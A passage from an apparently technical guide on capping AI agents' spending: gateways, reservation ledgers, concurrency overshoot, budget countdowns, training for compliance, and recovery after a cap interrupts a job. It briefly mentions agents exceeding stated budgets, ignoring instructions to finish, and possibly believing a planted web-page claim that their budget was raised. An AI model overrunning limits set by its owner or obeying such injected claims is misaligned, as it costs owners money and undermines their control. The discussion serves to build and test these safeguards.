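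A gateway closes that last gap if it alone holds the providers' keys. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes PayPal's gateway, which in September 2026 carried about 200 billion tokens a day and served more than 12,000 developers. Developers and their programs log in with company credentials, and the gateway adds the provider's key before forwarding each request. It can total a person's spending across several providers. It can also enforce a limit on a whole workflow. The program presents that limit in a digitally signed token, so it can't alter the amount. Managers of a business unit can request a higher cap for their staff, but they cannot approve their own requests.

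In PayPal's benchmark, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply. Dependence on the gateway is a bigger drawback. The gateway rejects every request if the service that checks budgets is down, so a fault there could stop agents across the company. A break-in at the gateway could expose access to every provider.

The provider records every call on the customer's account, whichever program made it. Khan considers provider limits stronger than any check in the customer's own code, since that code can't bypass them. But provider limits usually apply to an account, a project or a session, not to one sub-agent, and they don't count what the agent spends elsewhere.

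A cap on the cloud account can cover servers and databases as well as model calls, but it often takes effect late. Google's fastest caps take about ten minutes, and AWS's billing data lags by a day. A prepaid wallet can stop spending sooner. Khan mentions ATXP, a payment service that refuses requests from an agent whose wallet is empty, though a request already under way can still overspend.

| Place | What it can count | What it misses | Who can change the cap |
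|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Each sub-agent, task and tool call | Calls made outside the host | The developer, or an agent that can edit the host's files |
| Gateway | Model calls from many hosts to many providers | Local commands, rented servers, and calls that use a provider's key directly | The gateway's administrators |
| Model provider | Every model call on the account | Other providers' charges, and often which sub-agent made a call | Whoever manages the provider account |
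| Payment or cloud account | Many kinds of charge | The task behind a charge, and charges too recent for the billing data | Whoever manages the account |

For one agent and one provider, a cap in the host and a higher one at the provider are probably enough. The provider's cap covers calls that the host misses, and the host's cap stops ordinary overruns before they affect anything else on the account. A gateway is worth adding when many teams use several providers and nobody can inspect every host.

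### Checking after a call and reserving before it

The simplest check compares recorded spending with the cap between calls. Docker's software does this between turns, so a run can exceed its cap by the cost of the turn in progress, which can be large. Ye and Tan tested a research system with three agents on 50 topics. In one trial, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. They argue that no outside monitor can prevent this, because the host receives a call's token count only when the call ends.

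That is true of the exact cost, but a host can often calculate the maximum beforehand and refuse the call if the budget can't cover it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does this for every model call. Suppose a run has $1 left and the agent requests a call to Claude Opus 5.5 with a 50,000-token prompt and an 8,000-token output limit. The steps are as follows.

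1. Estimate the maximum. The host counts the tokens in the complete request, including the history and tool descriptions, and applies the highest price that could be due. For the prompt, that is the $5 per million for writing to the cache, or 25 cents. The longest possible output would cost 16 cents at $20 per million, so the maximum is 41 cents.
2. Reserve it. In one step that no other call can interrupt, the host checks that 41 cents is available and marks it as reserved. If the run has less than that, the host refuses the call. It saves the reservation to disk before sending anything.
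3. Make the call, with the same output limit that the estimate assumed.
4. Settle. The response shows that 48,000 prompt tokens came from the cache, 2,000 were new, and the model wrote 1,000. The real cost is 4 cents, and the host records it as spent.
5. Release the other 37 cents, which leaves the run with 96 cents.

Throughout, the host keeps three amounts that always add up to the cap:

cap = spent + reserved + available

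Spending can't pass the cap as long as no call costs more than its reservation. If a call does cost more, Chen and colleagues' gateway ends the run because its estimates are no longer reliable.

A run needs a larger cap under this method than it will actually spend. Ten calls like the one above cost 40 cents in all. But before the tenth, the run has spent 36 cents and needs another 41 for the reservation, or 77 cents altogether. With a cap of 50 cents, the host would refuse the fourth call. The smallest workable cap is

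the largest value, over all the run's calls, of (spent so far + reservation for the next call)

Chen and colleagues set their budgets from measurements of normal runs. An owner who has set a cap at the 99th percentile of past costs can get a similar result by adding the largest reservation a single call is likely to need. Chen and colleagues' full system hardly interfered with ordinary tasks. One model completed 76% of the tasks both with and without the system, and another completed 86% with it and 83% without it. Token use changed by less than 2% for either model.

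Reservations also leave some money unused at the end. In a live test of Khan's default estimate, with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the host completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. It reserved 1.04 cents per task, about 5.6 times the average cost of about 0.18 cents, so the remaining 0.96 cents wasn't enough for another task. The unused amount is always less than one reservation, so it hardly matters for a $20 cap with 41-cent reservations, but it was almost a fifth of the 5-cent cap. A cap smaller than one reservation would stop the agent before it did anything.

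Better estimates reduce the waste. Khan's default reserved 2.5 times the real cost in the median case, and an adaptive version reduced that to 2.1. Counting tokens exactly brought the ratio close to 1, but the extra request added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds before each call. That delay would be tolerable in an overnight job but annoying for a waiting user.

An exact count wouldn't have helped in the Opus example, where most of the gap came from cached text and unused output. The host could lower the output limit to 2,000 tokens, which would reduce the reservation to 29 cents, but the provider would then cut off any longer reply. Assuming the cached price for old text would reduce the reservation much further, but the call could then cost more than the amount reserved if the cache had expired.

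### When the maximum or the outcome is unknown

A reservation works only if the call can't cost more than the amount reserved. Khan warns that some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. These can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text. OpenAI's limit covers both reasoning and visible tokens, so the host can base the reservation on that limit alone. If a provider limits reasoning separately, the host has to add that limit to the reservation. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents per call. If the provider offers no limit on reasoning, the host can only guess how much to reserve, so the owner also needs a cap at the provider.

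The estimate can also be wrong if the host uses the wrong price. A host that uses only the ordinary price would reserve a fifth of what it needs for a long prompt to Claude Haiku 5.5. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a price list that can include a higher rate for long prompts. PayPal's administrators can change a price without installing new software, and the gateway keeps the old cost for calls that have already finished. A host should also reject calls to any model that has no listed price. Docker counts such a model as free, which keeps the agent working but means the dollar cap has no effect on that model.

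If the connection fails after the host sends a request, the host may not find out whether the provider did the work and charged for it or never received the request. If the host releases the reservation and tries again, the owner may pay twice while the ledger shows one charge. Chen and colleagues keep the money reserved until the gateway can establish the outcome, and don't repeat the call before then.

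*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents that can start other agents, takes a similar approach. If the host can show that a call never started, it releases the reservation. If the call may have started and there is no better measurement, the host charges the maximum. This protects the cap, but a bad connection can use up budget that was never spent. At 41 cents each, ten lost calls would take $4.10 from the budget, although the provider might have charged 40 cents for them or nothing. An owner with an unreliable connection should compare the ledger with the provider's records often and restore the difference.

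The same caution matters even more for actions, because retrying a payment request that timed out might pay the supplier twice. Agent libOS doesn't repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. It can look for a receipt if the developer has set up a way to check. Otherwise the outcome remains unknown, and the task may have to wait for a person.

Cancelled responses cause a less noticeable error. Many models send their output in pieces, with the usage figures at the end. If the user or the host cancels partway through, Khan notes, those figures may never arrive, and the host will record too little usage. PayPal's gateway at first lost some usage records this way. It now logs every call, including interrupted ones, but the company's budget checks use separate counters, which the gateway updates when a response ends. A complete log therefore doesn't prove that the cap counts interrupted calls.

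### Five sub-agents and one balance

Even with perfect estimates, agents that work at the same time can overspend a shared budget. Suppose a run has $10 left and starts five sub-agents, each about to spend $4. Each reads the $10 balance and goes ahead before the others' spending is recorded. Together they spend $20, although each balance check was accurate when it ran.

With reservations, the first sub-agent sets aside $4, leaving $6, and the second sets aside another $4, leaving $2. The host then refuses the other three, and the run spends $8.

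The possible damage depends on how many calls can be in progress at once. If there are n, each costing c, and the host checks the balance before a call but records the cost after it, then

overshoot ≤ (n − 1) × c

The five sub-agents could overspend by as much as $16 if they all started when exactly $4 was left. If only one call runs at a time, they can't overspend. This fits Khan's finding that, for a single agent, a four-line counter did as well as a specialised budget library. With the same estimates, neither went over its cap in 30 runs. A developer whose agent makes one call at a time therefore has little reason to install anything more elaborate than a counter.

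PayPal's gateway also checks recorded spending before a call and adds the cost afterwards, so its total leaves out calls in progress. If one person's agents have 20 calls under way at 4 cents each, they can overspend by 76 cents. That hardly matters against a monthly cap of several hundred dollars, but it would be a serious error for a run with a $1 cap.

Khan tried three corrected designs with the three sub-agents: a lock written in Python that lets only one sub-agent use the ledger at a time, the same lock written in Rust, and a budget divided in advance. None overspent in 30 trials each, while the original design overspent every time. The trials show that the fault is real and that each correction works, but they were too similar to show how often the fault occurs in practice.

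The fault appeared only with the smaller budgets. The three calls cost 0.069 cents in total. Without a lock, the sub-agents overspent budgets of 0.05 and 0.06 cents but stayed within budgets of 0.069 and 0.1 cents. A developer who tested the program with a generous budget would have missed the fault.

Khan's library, written in Rust, guards against programmers forgetting the lock. Rust's compiler can reject code that copies a value or uses it twice, before the program ever runs. Khan wrote the faulty design in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This makes the mistake harder to introduce, but the cap is no stricter than one with a correct lock in Python. None of the projects in Khan's catalog of overspending incidents uses Rust, so most developers will have to rely on the lock and a good test.

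Neither method is enough when copies of the host run on several servers, because each copy has its own memory. The copies need one shared ledger, such as a database that checks the balance and makes the reservation in a single transaction. If they lose contact with the ledger, they have to either stop work or risk exceeding the cap. I think they should stop if the cap is on money or irreversible actions.

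### Dividing a budget or sharing it

A host also has to decide how much each sub-agent may use. Ye and Tan divide the budget before work begins. They suggest keeping 10 to 15% back for unexpected costs. The rest can go out in equal shares, in shares that reflect how hard each task looks, or in response to requests, with a ceiling so that no agent can claim too much. For shares based on difficulty, each agent gets

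(its weight ÷ the sum of all weights) × (total budget − reserve)

If $1 of a $10 budget is held in reserve and the other $9 is divided among three agents with weights of 4, 3 and 2, they get $4, $3 and $2. If the first agent finishes after spending $2.50, its unspent $1.50 goes into the reserve, and an agent that runs short can draw on the reserve, which is now $2.50.

In all 50 trials of Ye and Tan's research system, the agents' shares added up to no more than the total budget. But this didn't stop agents from using more than their shares, and one of those trials included the agent that used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000. Even a reserve of 15% of the system's 100,000 tokens would have been 1,000 tokens too small to cover the excess. Reserving the tokens for each call before it ran would have prevented most or all of the excess.

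In Agent libOS, the limits a parent agent gives its sub-agents can add up to more than its own budget. When an agent uses a resource, the system charges that use to the agent, to the agent that started it, and so on up to the first one. Suppose a parent has 100,000 tokens and starts two sub-agents with limits of 60,000 each. If the first uses 60,000, the second can use at most 40,000, because that is all the parent has left. An agent therefore can't get more budget by starting more sub-agents.

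Shared charging makes better use of the budget when the amount of work is hard to predict. If Ye and Tan's method gave each sub-agent 50,000 tokens, a sub-agent that needed 60,000 would have to wait until the other finished and returned its unused tokens. With shared charging, it could continue. But a busy sub-agent can leave too little for the others. In another of Khan's live tests, four sub-agents shared a pool of 5 cents. They stayed within it, but one made eleven calls and another only two. If part of a job, such as the final report, has to finish, the owner should set money aside for it and let the other parts share the rest.

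Docker's software can combine budgets at different levels, like the workflow limits inside a company budget that Mohammadi tested. Agents that list the same budget name share that budget, and a run-wide budget also applies.

Zhang's system counts tool calls, model calls, tokens, file access and computing time, but not money. It also counts a model call as one even if the software had to send the request several times. If the provider charges for more than one of those attempts, the ledger can record fewer calls than the provider bills for, so the owner still needs a dollar limit at the gateway or the provider.

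### Testing the cap before relying on it

An owner can test for these faults before an agent spends real money. PayPal tests its gateway against a simulated model provider, which charges no fees and can fail on demand. Four tests cover the most likely problems.

- Concurrency: start five sub-agents at once with a budget that covers only two of their calls. The host should let two proceed and refuse three. Making the imitation provider respond slowly keeps the calls in progress at the same time, which gives the fault a chance to appear.
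- Restart: shut the host down after it has sent a call and before the response arrives. When it starts again, the ledger should still contain the earlier spending and the reservation. Docker's server would fail this test, because it holds its budget counters in memory. After a restart, it can restore a session's conversation and past cost, but the session gets a fresh allowance. A session with a $5 cap could spend about $20 if the server restarted three times. Chen and colleagues avoid this by saving each grant under the identity of its task, so restarting, retrying or renaming the agent doesn't renew it.
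- Cancelled streams: cut off a long response halfway and compare the ledger with the provider's record of the call. The host should keep the full reservation until it has the real figure.
- Changed prices: double a model's price during a run. The next reservation should use the new price, and the cost of finished calls should stay the same. Then remove the price altogether, and check that the host refuses the next call instead of treating it as free.

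## Telling the agent how much budget remains

A hard cap works even if the agent doesn't know about it. But an agent that doesn't know may be halfway through an edit when the host refuses its next call, or may give up after ten searches when it could have made a hundred. Telling the agent its budget can prevent both problems, though the benefit varies a lot between tasks. The cap is still needed, because no model in the tests below kept to a stated budget reliably enough to do without one.

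### From one sentence to a running balance

The simplest method is to state a limit in the prompt. TALE (2024) did this for single answers and, according to Ye and Tan, cut token use by 68% while accuracy fell by less than 5%. TALE also found that models often exceeded the stated budget when it was tight, an effect it named "token elasticity". BudgetThinker (2025) tried to correct this by inserting markers that showed the remaining budget into the model's text as it wrote, and by training the model to follow them. SelfBudgeter trained models to predict how many tokens a problem would need.

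These methods controlled the length of one answer. An agent uses its budget over many calls and can't foresee how long each tool result will be, so the figure it is given at the start soon goes out of date. A countdown keeps the figure current. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the host sends the agent a message each time it has used another tenth of its budget. At nine tenths, the host tells it to finish with the best answer it has. If the agent continues until the budget runs out, the system submits its latest output, which may not be its best.

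### An allowance that agents left unused

An agent can also waste a budget by leaving most of it unused. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-search agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. An ordinary agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3% right with a limit of 10 searches and 10 page visits, and 12.6% with a limit of 100 of each. The larger allowance made little difference because the agent hardly used it, averaging 14 searches and one or two page visits. It stopped because it had an answer that seemed good enough or had run out of ideas, and nothing in its prompt showed that more than 80 searches remained.

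Liu and colleagues' remedy, the Budget Tracker, is a short piece of text. It starts with advice on how to use the tools when the budget is large or small. After every tool result, the host adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, with an instruction to make the best use of the remaining calls. With a limit of 10, the tracker raised accuracy to 12.8%, about what the ordinary agent achieved with 100, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. With a limit of 100, the agent with the tracker reached 14.6%.

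The same text also helped agents with customer service for a simulated shop and with the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares agents under the same limit on tool calls.

| Task and limit | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
| Shop, 10 calls | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.64¢ | 2.72¢ |
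| Shop, 50 calls | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.89¢ | 3.04¢ |
| Coding, 50 calls | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.50¢ | 18.88¢ |
| Coding, 70 calls | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.59¢ | 23.31¢ |

The largest gain came in coding with a limit of 50 calls. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 calls on average, so the limit must have cut off many runs before the agent had a working repair. With the tracker, it used almost the same number of calls but solved about 50% more problems. When the limit rose to 70, fewer runs were short of calls and the gain shrank to 7 points.

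The tracker also raised the cost per task in every row. An agent that learns it has plenty of budget left tends to keep working, which is worthwhile if the extra work leads to more successes. It did in coding, where the cost per solved problem fell from about 50 cents to 34 under the tighter limit. In web search under a limit of 10, however, the cost per correct answer rose slightly. Telling an agent it has a generous budget is therefore unlikely to reduce the owner's bill.

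Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS, which plans according to how many calls remain. It first sorts the clues in a question into those that suggest candidate answers and those useful only for checking them. The agent keeps a branching checklist of steps, including failed ones so it doesn't repeat them, and widens or narrows the search as the budget changes. When it proposes an answer, a second routine checks it against each condition in the question. The routine then accepts the answer, continues the same line of search, or switches to another if the evidence contradicts the answer or too little budget is left to continue. Before continuing or switching, it replaces the history with a summary. At the end, a model picks the best of the verified answers.

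With 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, nearly twice as many as the ordinary agent. It also made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question, and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the ordinary agent. The comparison is fairer when the ordinary agent can try several times and take the most common answer. On a similar set of questions in Chinese, BATS reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question when it stopped at its first verified answer, while the ordinary agent needed more than 50 cents of repeated attempts to match that accuracy. The improvement therefore came partly from planning and checking, not only from spending more.

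### Six problems and one budget

Liu and colleagues gave each question its own budget. An agent with one budget for several tasks also has to decide how to divide it among them. R³-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, tests this with contests in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, and the model isn't told which are which. For the whole contest, each model gets either 20% or 80% of what it used on average without a budget. In one version, the model writes a single long answer and knows only its total budget. In the other, it works as an agent with tools and can see how many actions it has used and how many remain.

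They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times each. From these results they calculated the best way to divide the contest's budget and the score it should give, which they call the oracle. The share of that score the model failed to reach is

gap = (oracle score − contest score) ÷ oracle score

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working as an agent with 20% of its usual budget, solved an average of 2.60 of six programming problems, 47% below the oracle score of 4.90. The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version, and tied in the other. When models wrote a single answer under the looser budget, even an equal split of the budget did better than the model's own choices for at least three of six models.

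Both yardsticks make the alternative look somewhat better than it is. The oracle divides the budget after seeing the results, so it benefits from lucky runs, and the equal split counts a problem as solved if any one successful attempt was short enough. Still, luck wouldn't produce the pattern in the models' mistakes. The models largely used up the budget in the order the problems arrived. When they wrote a single answer, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first under both budgets, although the order was random. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, compared with an equal share of 17%.

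The gap was smaller for agents than for single answers in 27 of 36 comparisons. The visible balance may have helped, but the agents also had tools and could test their work. Seeing the balance often didn't change what they did. Four of the six models substantially changed strategy in response to new evidence in 39% to 63% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never did. When agents on the tight budget missed a problem that the oracle would have funded, it was most often because they had spent the money on other problems. With more money, agents more often abandoned partway through a problem that they had solved when it was their only problem.

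Some agents came close to the oracle. Under the looser budget, Claude Opus 4.8 had gaps of 3% in mathematics, 4% in abstract reasoning and 11% in programming, but its programming gap rose to 37% under the tight budget. If a capable agent gets most of the budget it would normally use, its owner loses little by letting it divide that budget. Under a tight budget, the host can help by making some of the decisions itself.

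Wang and colleagues tested one such rule on three models, requiring the agent to make a quick attempt at every problem before taking a second step that counted against its budget on any of them. In programming, the rule raised DeepSeek's score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also improved the other two models' scores. In abstract reasoning, it cut Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. A quick attempt at a program produces error messages and test results that show whether more work is likely to help, while a quick attempt at a puzzle may use up an action and reveal nothing.

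### A neutral sentence as a control

Liu and colleagues compared an agent that received extra text with one that received none, so the difference could have come from the budget figures or just from the extra text. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to separate the two. They had an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repair 136 short Python programs four times under each condition. After each attempt, the model received only the number of hidden tests its program had passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

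| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, nothing added to the prompt | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the agent its enforced cap raised success by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but a neutral sentence describing the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations raised it by 7.2 points. The difference between stating the budget and using the neutral sentence was −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown after every attempt did no better than a neutral line in the same place, and neither did several other wordings. Under a tighter cap, with only enough budget for one attempt, stating the budget did slightly worse than the neutral sentence.

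The second row is the clearest evidence against relying on the model to enforce its own limit. The model was told its budget was 1,532 tokens, but without a hard cap, it used six times that on average.

The Budget Tracker's gains may still be real despite these results. In Nabi and colleagues' test, the agent had almost nothing to plan. It wrote a whole program each time and had room for only one or two tries, while a coding agent with 50 calls has to decide how long to read before it starts editing. An agent can also count its remaining calls exactly but not its own tokens, and Nabi and colleagues suggest that knowing a budget may help more when the unit is countable. The tracker gave the agent advice on using tools along with the numbers. Its 19-point gain in coding is much larger than the effect of a neutral sentence in Nabi and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different models.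 Its gains of 1 to 3 points in web search are small enough that any added text might have produced them.

### How well agents foresee their own costs

To plan around its remaining budget, an agent has to know roughly how much the rest of the job will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed them to the same model. After each turn, the model had to give a range for the amount still needed or declare the task impossible. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and warehouse management.

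In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. They mostly recognised failure in the last fifth of the run, when stopping saved little. Models that solved more tasks weren't much better at forecasting.

The late warnings still have some value. If the host had ended each run the first time the model called the task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but overall success would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 300 of 1,000 runs fail at $3 each, halving their cost saves $450, but a 3-point fall in success loses 30 finished tasks. Stopping early is then worthwhile only if a finished task is worth less than about $15. The savings also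 leave out the tokens used to ask the model for a forecast on every turn. For valuable work, the host could respond to the model's warning by asking a person before spending more.

Agents may also spend more or less as the budget changes without spending it on the right things. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a price list on which a local search cost 18 units and a deep-research tool cost 260. In 115 tasks, only the expensive tool could find the answer, and finding it cost about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 bought deep research in none of these tasks with a budget of 202 units, in one with 370 and in three with 644. It usually kept its spending low by giving up or answering from memory.

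Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. In 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, it bought deep research in 1% of cases under the two smaller budgets and in 19% under the largest. An agent that stays within its budget therefore hasn't necessarily spent it well. An owner can check by looking at failed runs. If many ended with most of the budget unspent, the agent is giving up too early, and a higher limit won't help.

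### Training a model to keep to a budget

Developers can also train a model to keep within its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to operate simulated phone and computer apps. On every turn, the model read its total and remaining budget, measured in steps, tokens or calls to the apps. Without training, the larger model kept within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, despite seeing this countdown. With 36 steps, the untrained larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget, and the untrained smaller model completed 19%.

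Training by reinforcement learning means letting the model attempt many tasks and adjusting it towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. The simplest of Lamb and colleagues' effective rewards gives 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else. A stricter version gives −1 for going over budget, even if the task succeeds. The difference matters when an agent is close to its limit. Suppose one more attempt has a chance p of succeeding within budget and will otherwise overspend, while stopping now earns 0. The expected rewards for trying are

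simple reward: p

strict reward: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Trying is always worthwhile under the simple reward, but under the strict one it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one half, so the model should learn to stop sooner. Consistent with this, the strict reward generally produced the best compliance, but its success rate within budget was on average 6.0 points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the simple reward.

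Ending every training run when it reached its budget worked worse than either of the other methods, scoring 7.6 points below the best. A model that never overspends in training can't learn from the consequences. If it is allowed to overspend and then gets no reward, it can learn which actions put it over budget.

The trained models grouped about 1.9 app calls into each step when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 when they had 32. A model that Lamb and colleagues trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvement carried over to budget sizes not used in training and to a different set of assistant tasks. But no method produced perfect compliance across all budgets and tasks, so the owner of a trained model still needs a hard cap. Most owners can't retrain the models they rent, so they have to use whatever budget features the provider offers.

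### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic offers a beta feature that tells several Claude models how much of their budget remains. The developer sets a task budget in tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert into the conversation a countdown that only the model can see. The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written answers, and counts each one once, even if the host resends it many times.

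Anthropic's documentation gives an example with a budget of 100,000 tokens, in which a developer asks Claude to check a code repository for security problems.

| Turn | What the countdown counts | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 from the tool's result, 4,000 of reasoning and another call | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 from the second result, 6,000 for the final report | 81,000 |

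Over three turns, the countdown recorded 19,000 tokens of the task's budget as used. The owner paid for about 20,800 tokens of input and 15,000 of output, nearly twice as many, and the gap grows with every turn.

The host can tell Anthropic how much of the budget remains. If it lowers that figure each turn to match its own total while also resending the full history, the countdown drops too fast and Claude finishes early. Changing the figure also invalidates the cached prompt, which raises the price of input. Anthropic advises setting the budget once and not changing it, unless the host replaces old messages with a summary. In that case the server has no record of what the agent spent before, so the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the host supplies the remaining amount.

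The smallest task budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, which can be too small for a long task. Given that budget for several hours of coding, Claude may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop early with part of the work done. A developer might mistake this for a refusal and spend days rewriting the prompt. Anthropic recommends raising the budget before changing anything else. It suggests starting at the 99th percentile of token use in runs without a task budget, with tokens counted the same way as in the countdown. The developer can then test higher and lower values.

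Claude can also exceed the budget. Anthropic says this may happen when stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it, but doesn't say how often it happens or by how much. Developers can set a hard limit on the output of each request, but this doesn't limit the number of requests.

### A stated budget under a hard cap

An agent that imposes a budget on itself can finish in an orderly way. If it knows it has five calls left, it can skip a second round of checks, save its work and write down what remains. The host can't make those choices, because it has the price of the next call but little information about the call's purpose. An enforced cap that the agent doesn't know about stops the work wherever it happens to be.

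Enforcement still holds when the agent's judgement fails. A model may miscount, as the low forecasts in Lin and colleagues' tests suggest it will. It may prioritise completing the task over staying within the limit, or decide, as Claude sometimes does, that finishing an action is the lesser harm. It might also believe a false claim on a web page that the owner has doubled the budget, but that claim doesn't change the host's counter. *Agent in a Bottle* shows how common ordinary failures are. Its agents knew that they had 5 million tokens and had a tool for handing in their work, yet many kept going until the host stopped them.

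Owners can get both benefits by telling the agent one budget and enforcing a higher one. *PACE* (2026), a planning system for robots and similar machines, does this for reasoning. Its prompt gives the model a number of tokens and suggests how to use them, such as acting at once if there are fewer than 100. If the model is still reasoning at 1.2 times the stated number, the software cuts it off and makes it choose an action. The extra 20% allows for normal variation, and the cutoff ensures that the machine acts in time.

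For an agent with a dollar cap, the gap between the stated budget and the enforced cap has to cover the cost of finishing. Suppose the cap is $10 and the agent needs three more calls to wrap up. Each call costs 4 cents, but the host must reserve 41 cents before it starts. The agent therefore needs 49 cents, which is 8 cents for the first two calls plus the 41-cent reservation for the third. The owner could state a budget of at most about $9.50, and that leaves enough only if the agent starts wrapping up exactly on time. Using PACE's ratio, the owner would state about $8.30, which allows for an agent that notices late. If the agent's countdown is in tokens or calls, the owner has to convert the dollar amount using records of similar runs.

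The stated budget can be well below the cap. If most tasks cost $2 and the cap is $10 to allow for rare hard ones, telling the agent it has $8.30 may encourage it to buy things an easy task doesn't need, as Gemini did with deep research. Stating $3 or $4 would suit most tasks better, and the agent could ask for more on a hard one. It may instead give up on hard tasks without asking, so the owner should watch for runs that end early and unfinished.

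Because the benefit depends so much on the model and the work, an owner with enough runs should measure it. Nabi and colleagues' placebo is easy to copy: half of the runs, chosen at random, get the budget message, and the other half get a neutral sentence of the same length under the same hard cap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d in a success rate of about p, each half needs roughly

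16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² runs

With a success rate of 60%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,500 runs in each half, or three days at 1,000 runs a day. Detecting a gain as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' coding test would take about 110 runs in each half. The owner should compare costs as well as successes, since a message that helps the agent finish more tasks may also lead it to spend more on each one.

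## When an agent reaches a cap in the middle of a task

Suppose a company asks an agent to raise 1,000 customers' monthly fees by 5% and e-mail each customer about the change. The agent works in batches of ten customers, using one model call to change their fees and the next to e-mail them. Each call costs 5 cents, and the run has a cap of $6. The agent reaches the cap after one call to read the customer list, 60 to change fees and 59 to send e-mails. The database now holds 600 new fees and 400 old ones, and ten of the customers with new fees have not been told.

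### What each response leaves behind

The table shows seven ways to respond to a cap and the state of the job after each.

| Response | What happens | New fees | E-mails sent | What is left of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated output | The provider cuts off a reply after six of its ten fee changes | 590 or 596 | 590 | The history, ending in half a reply |
| Error | The host refuses the next call and exits | 600 | 590 | Nothing, unless the host saved the history |
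| Killed process | A time limit ends the host program while e-mails are going out | 600 | 590 to 600 | Whatever the host had written to disk |
| Pause | The host makes no more calls and waits | 600 | 590 | Everything |
| Forced summary | The host withdraws the tools and asks for a report | 600 | 590 | The history and a report |
| Cheaper model | The host changes models before the cap | 1,000 | 1,000 | A finished job, half of it by a weaker model |
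| Request for more | The host pauses and asks a person | 600 | 590 | Everything, until the person decides |

Truncation usually comes from a cap on the length of one reply. The host can carry out the six complete changes or discard the whole reply. Discarding is safer, because the missing part might have contained an exception. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) used a stricter rule, allowing 3,000 output tokens per reply and ending the attempt if a reply used them all without producing a usable instruction.

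A killed process is the hardest case to recover from because, as with a lost connection, it is unclear whether the last e-mails went out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) killed processes at different points and checked whether a new process would continue the work. When the old process had saved its changes but not yet recorded that it had finished, the new one refused to continue in all five trials. When that record was already on disk, the new process continued in all five trials.

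Starting again from the top of the list would be worse than stopping. The first 600 customers would get a second 5% rise, for a total of 10.25%, and 590 of them would get a second e-mail. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent wouldn't help because, as Zhang notes of Agent libOS, that doesn't undo changes the agent has made elsewhere, such as in the database. *Work Agents* (2026) advises a resuming agent to check what happened before retrying or repairing anything. The owner can also make repeated price changes harmless by giving the agent a list of final amounts, such as $21 a month, instead of a percentage.

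The ten customers without e-mails are easy to overlook. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "uncompensated residue" for effects of an abandoned job that nobody reversed. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a customer who receives a refund but no message about it, while the system reports success. A report of "600 of 1,000 done" would hide the same kind of gap. The owner can either send the ten e-mails or restore the ten old fees, but restoring them requires a record of what they were.

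A host that switches to a cheaper model has to do so before the agent reaches the cap, while there is still money to pay for it. If the cheaper model costs a cent per call, the host could switch after 490 customers, with $4.95 spent, and finish the list for $5.97. But the owner should have used the cheaper model from the start if it can do the work reliably, and if it can't, it will make mistakes with the last 510 customers.

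### Anthropic's session budgets

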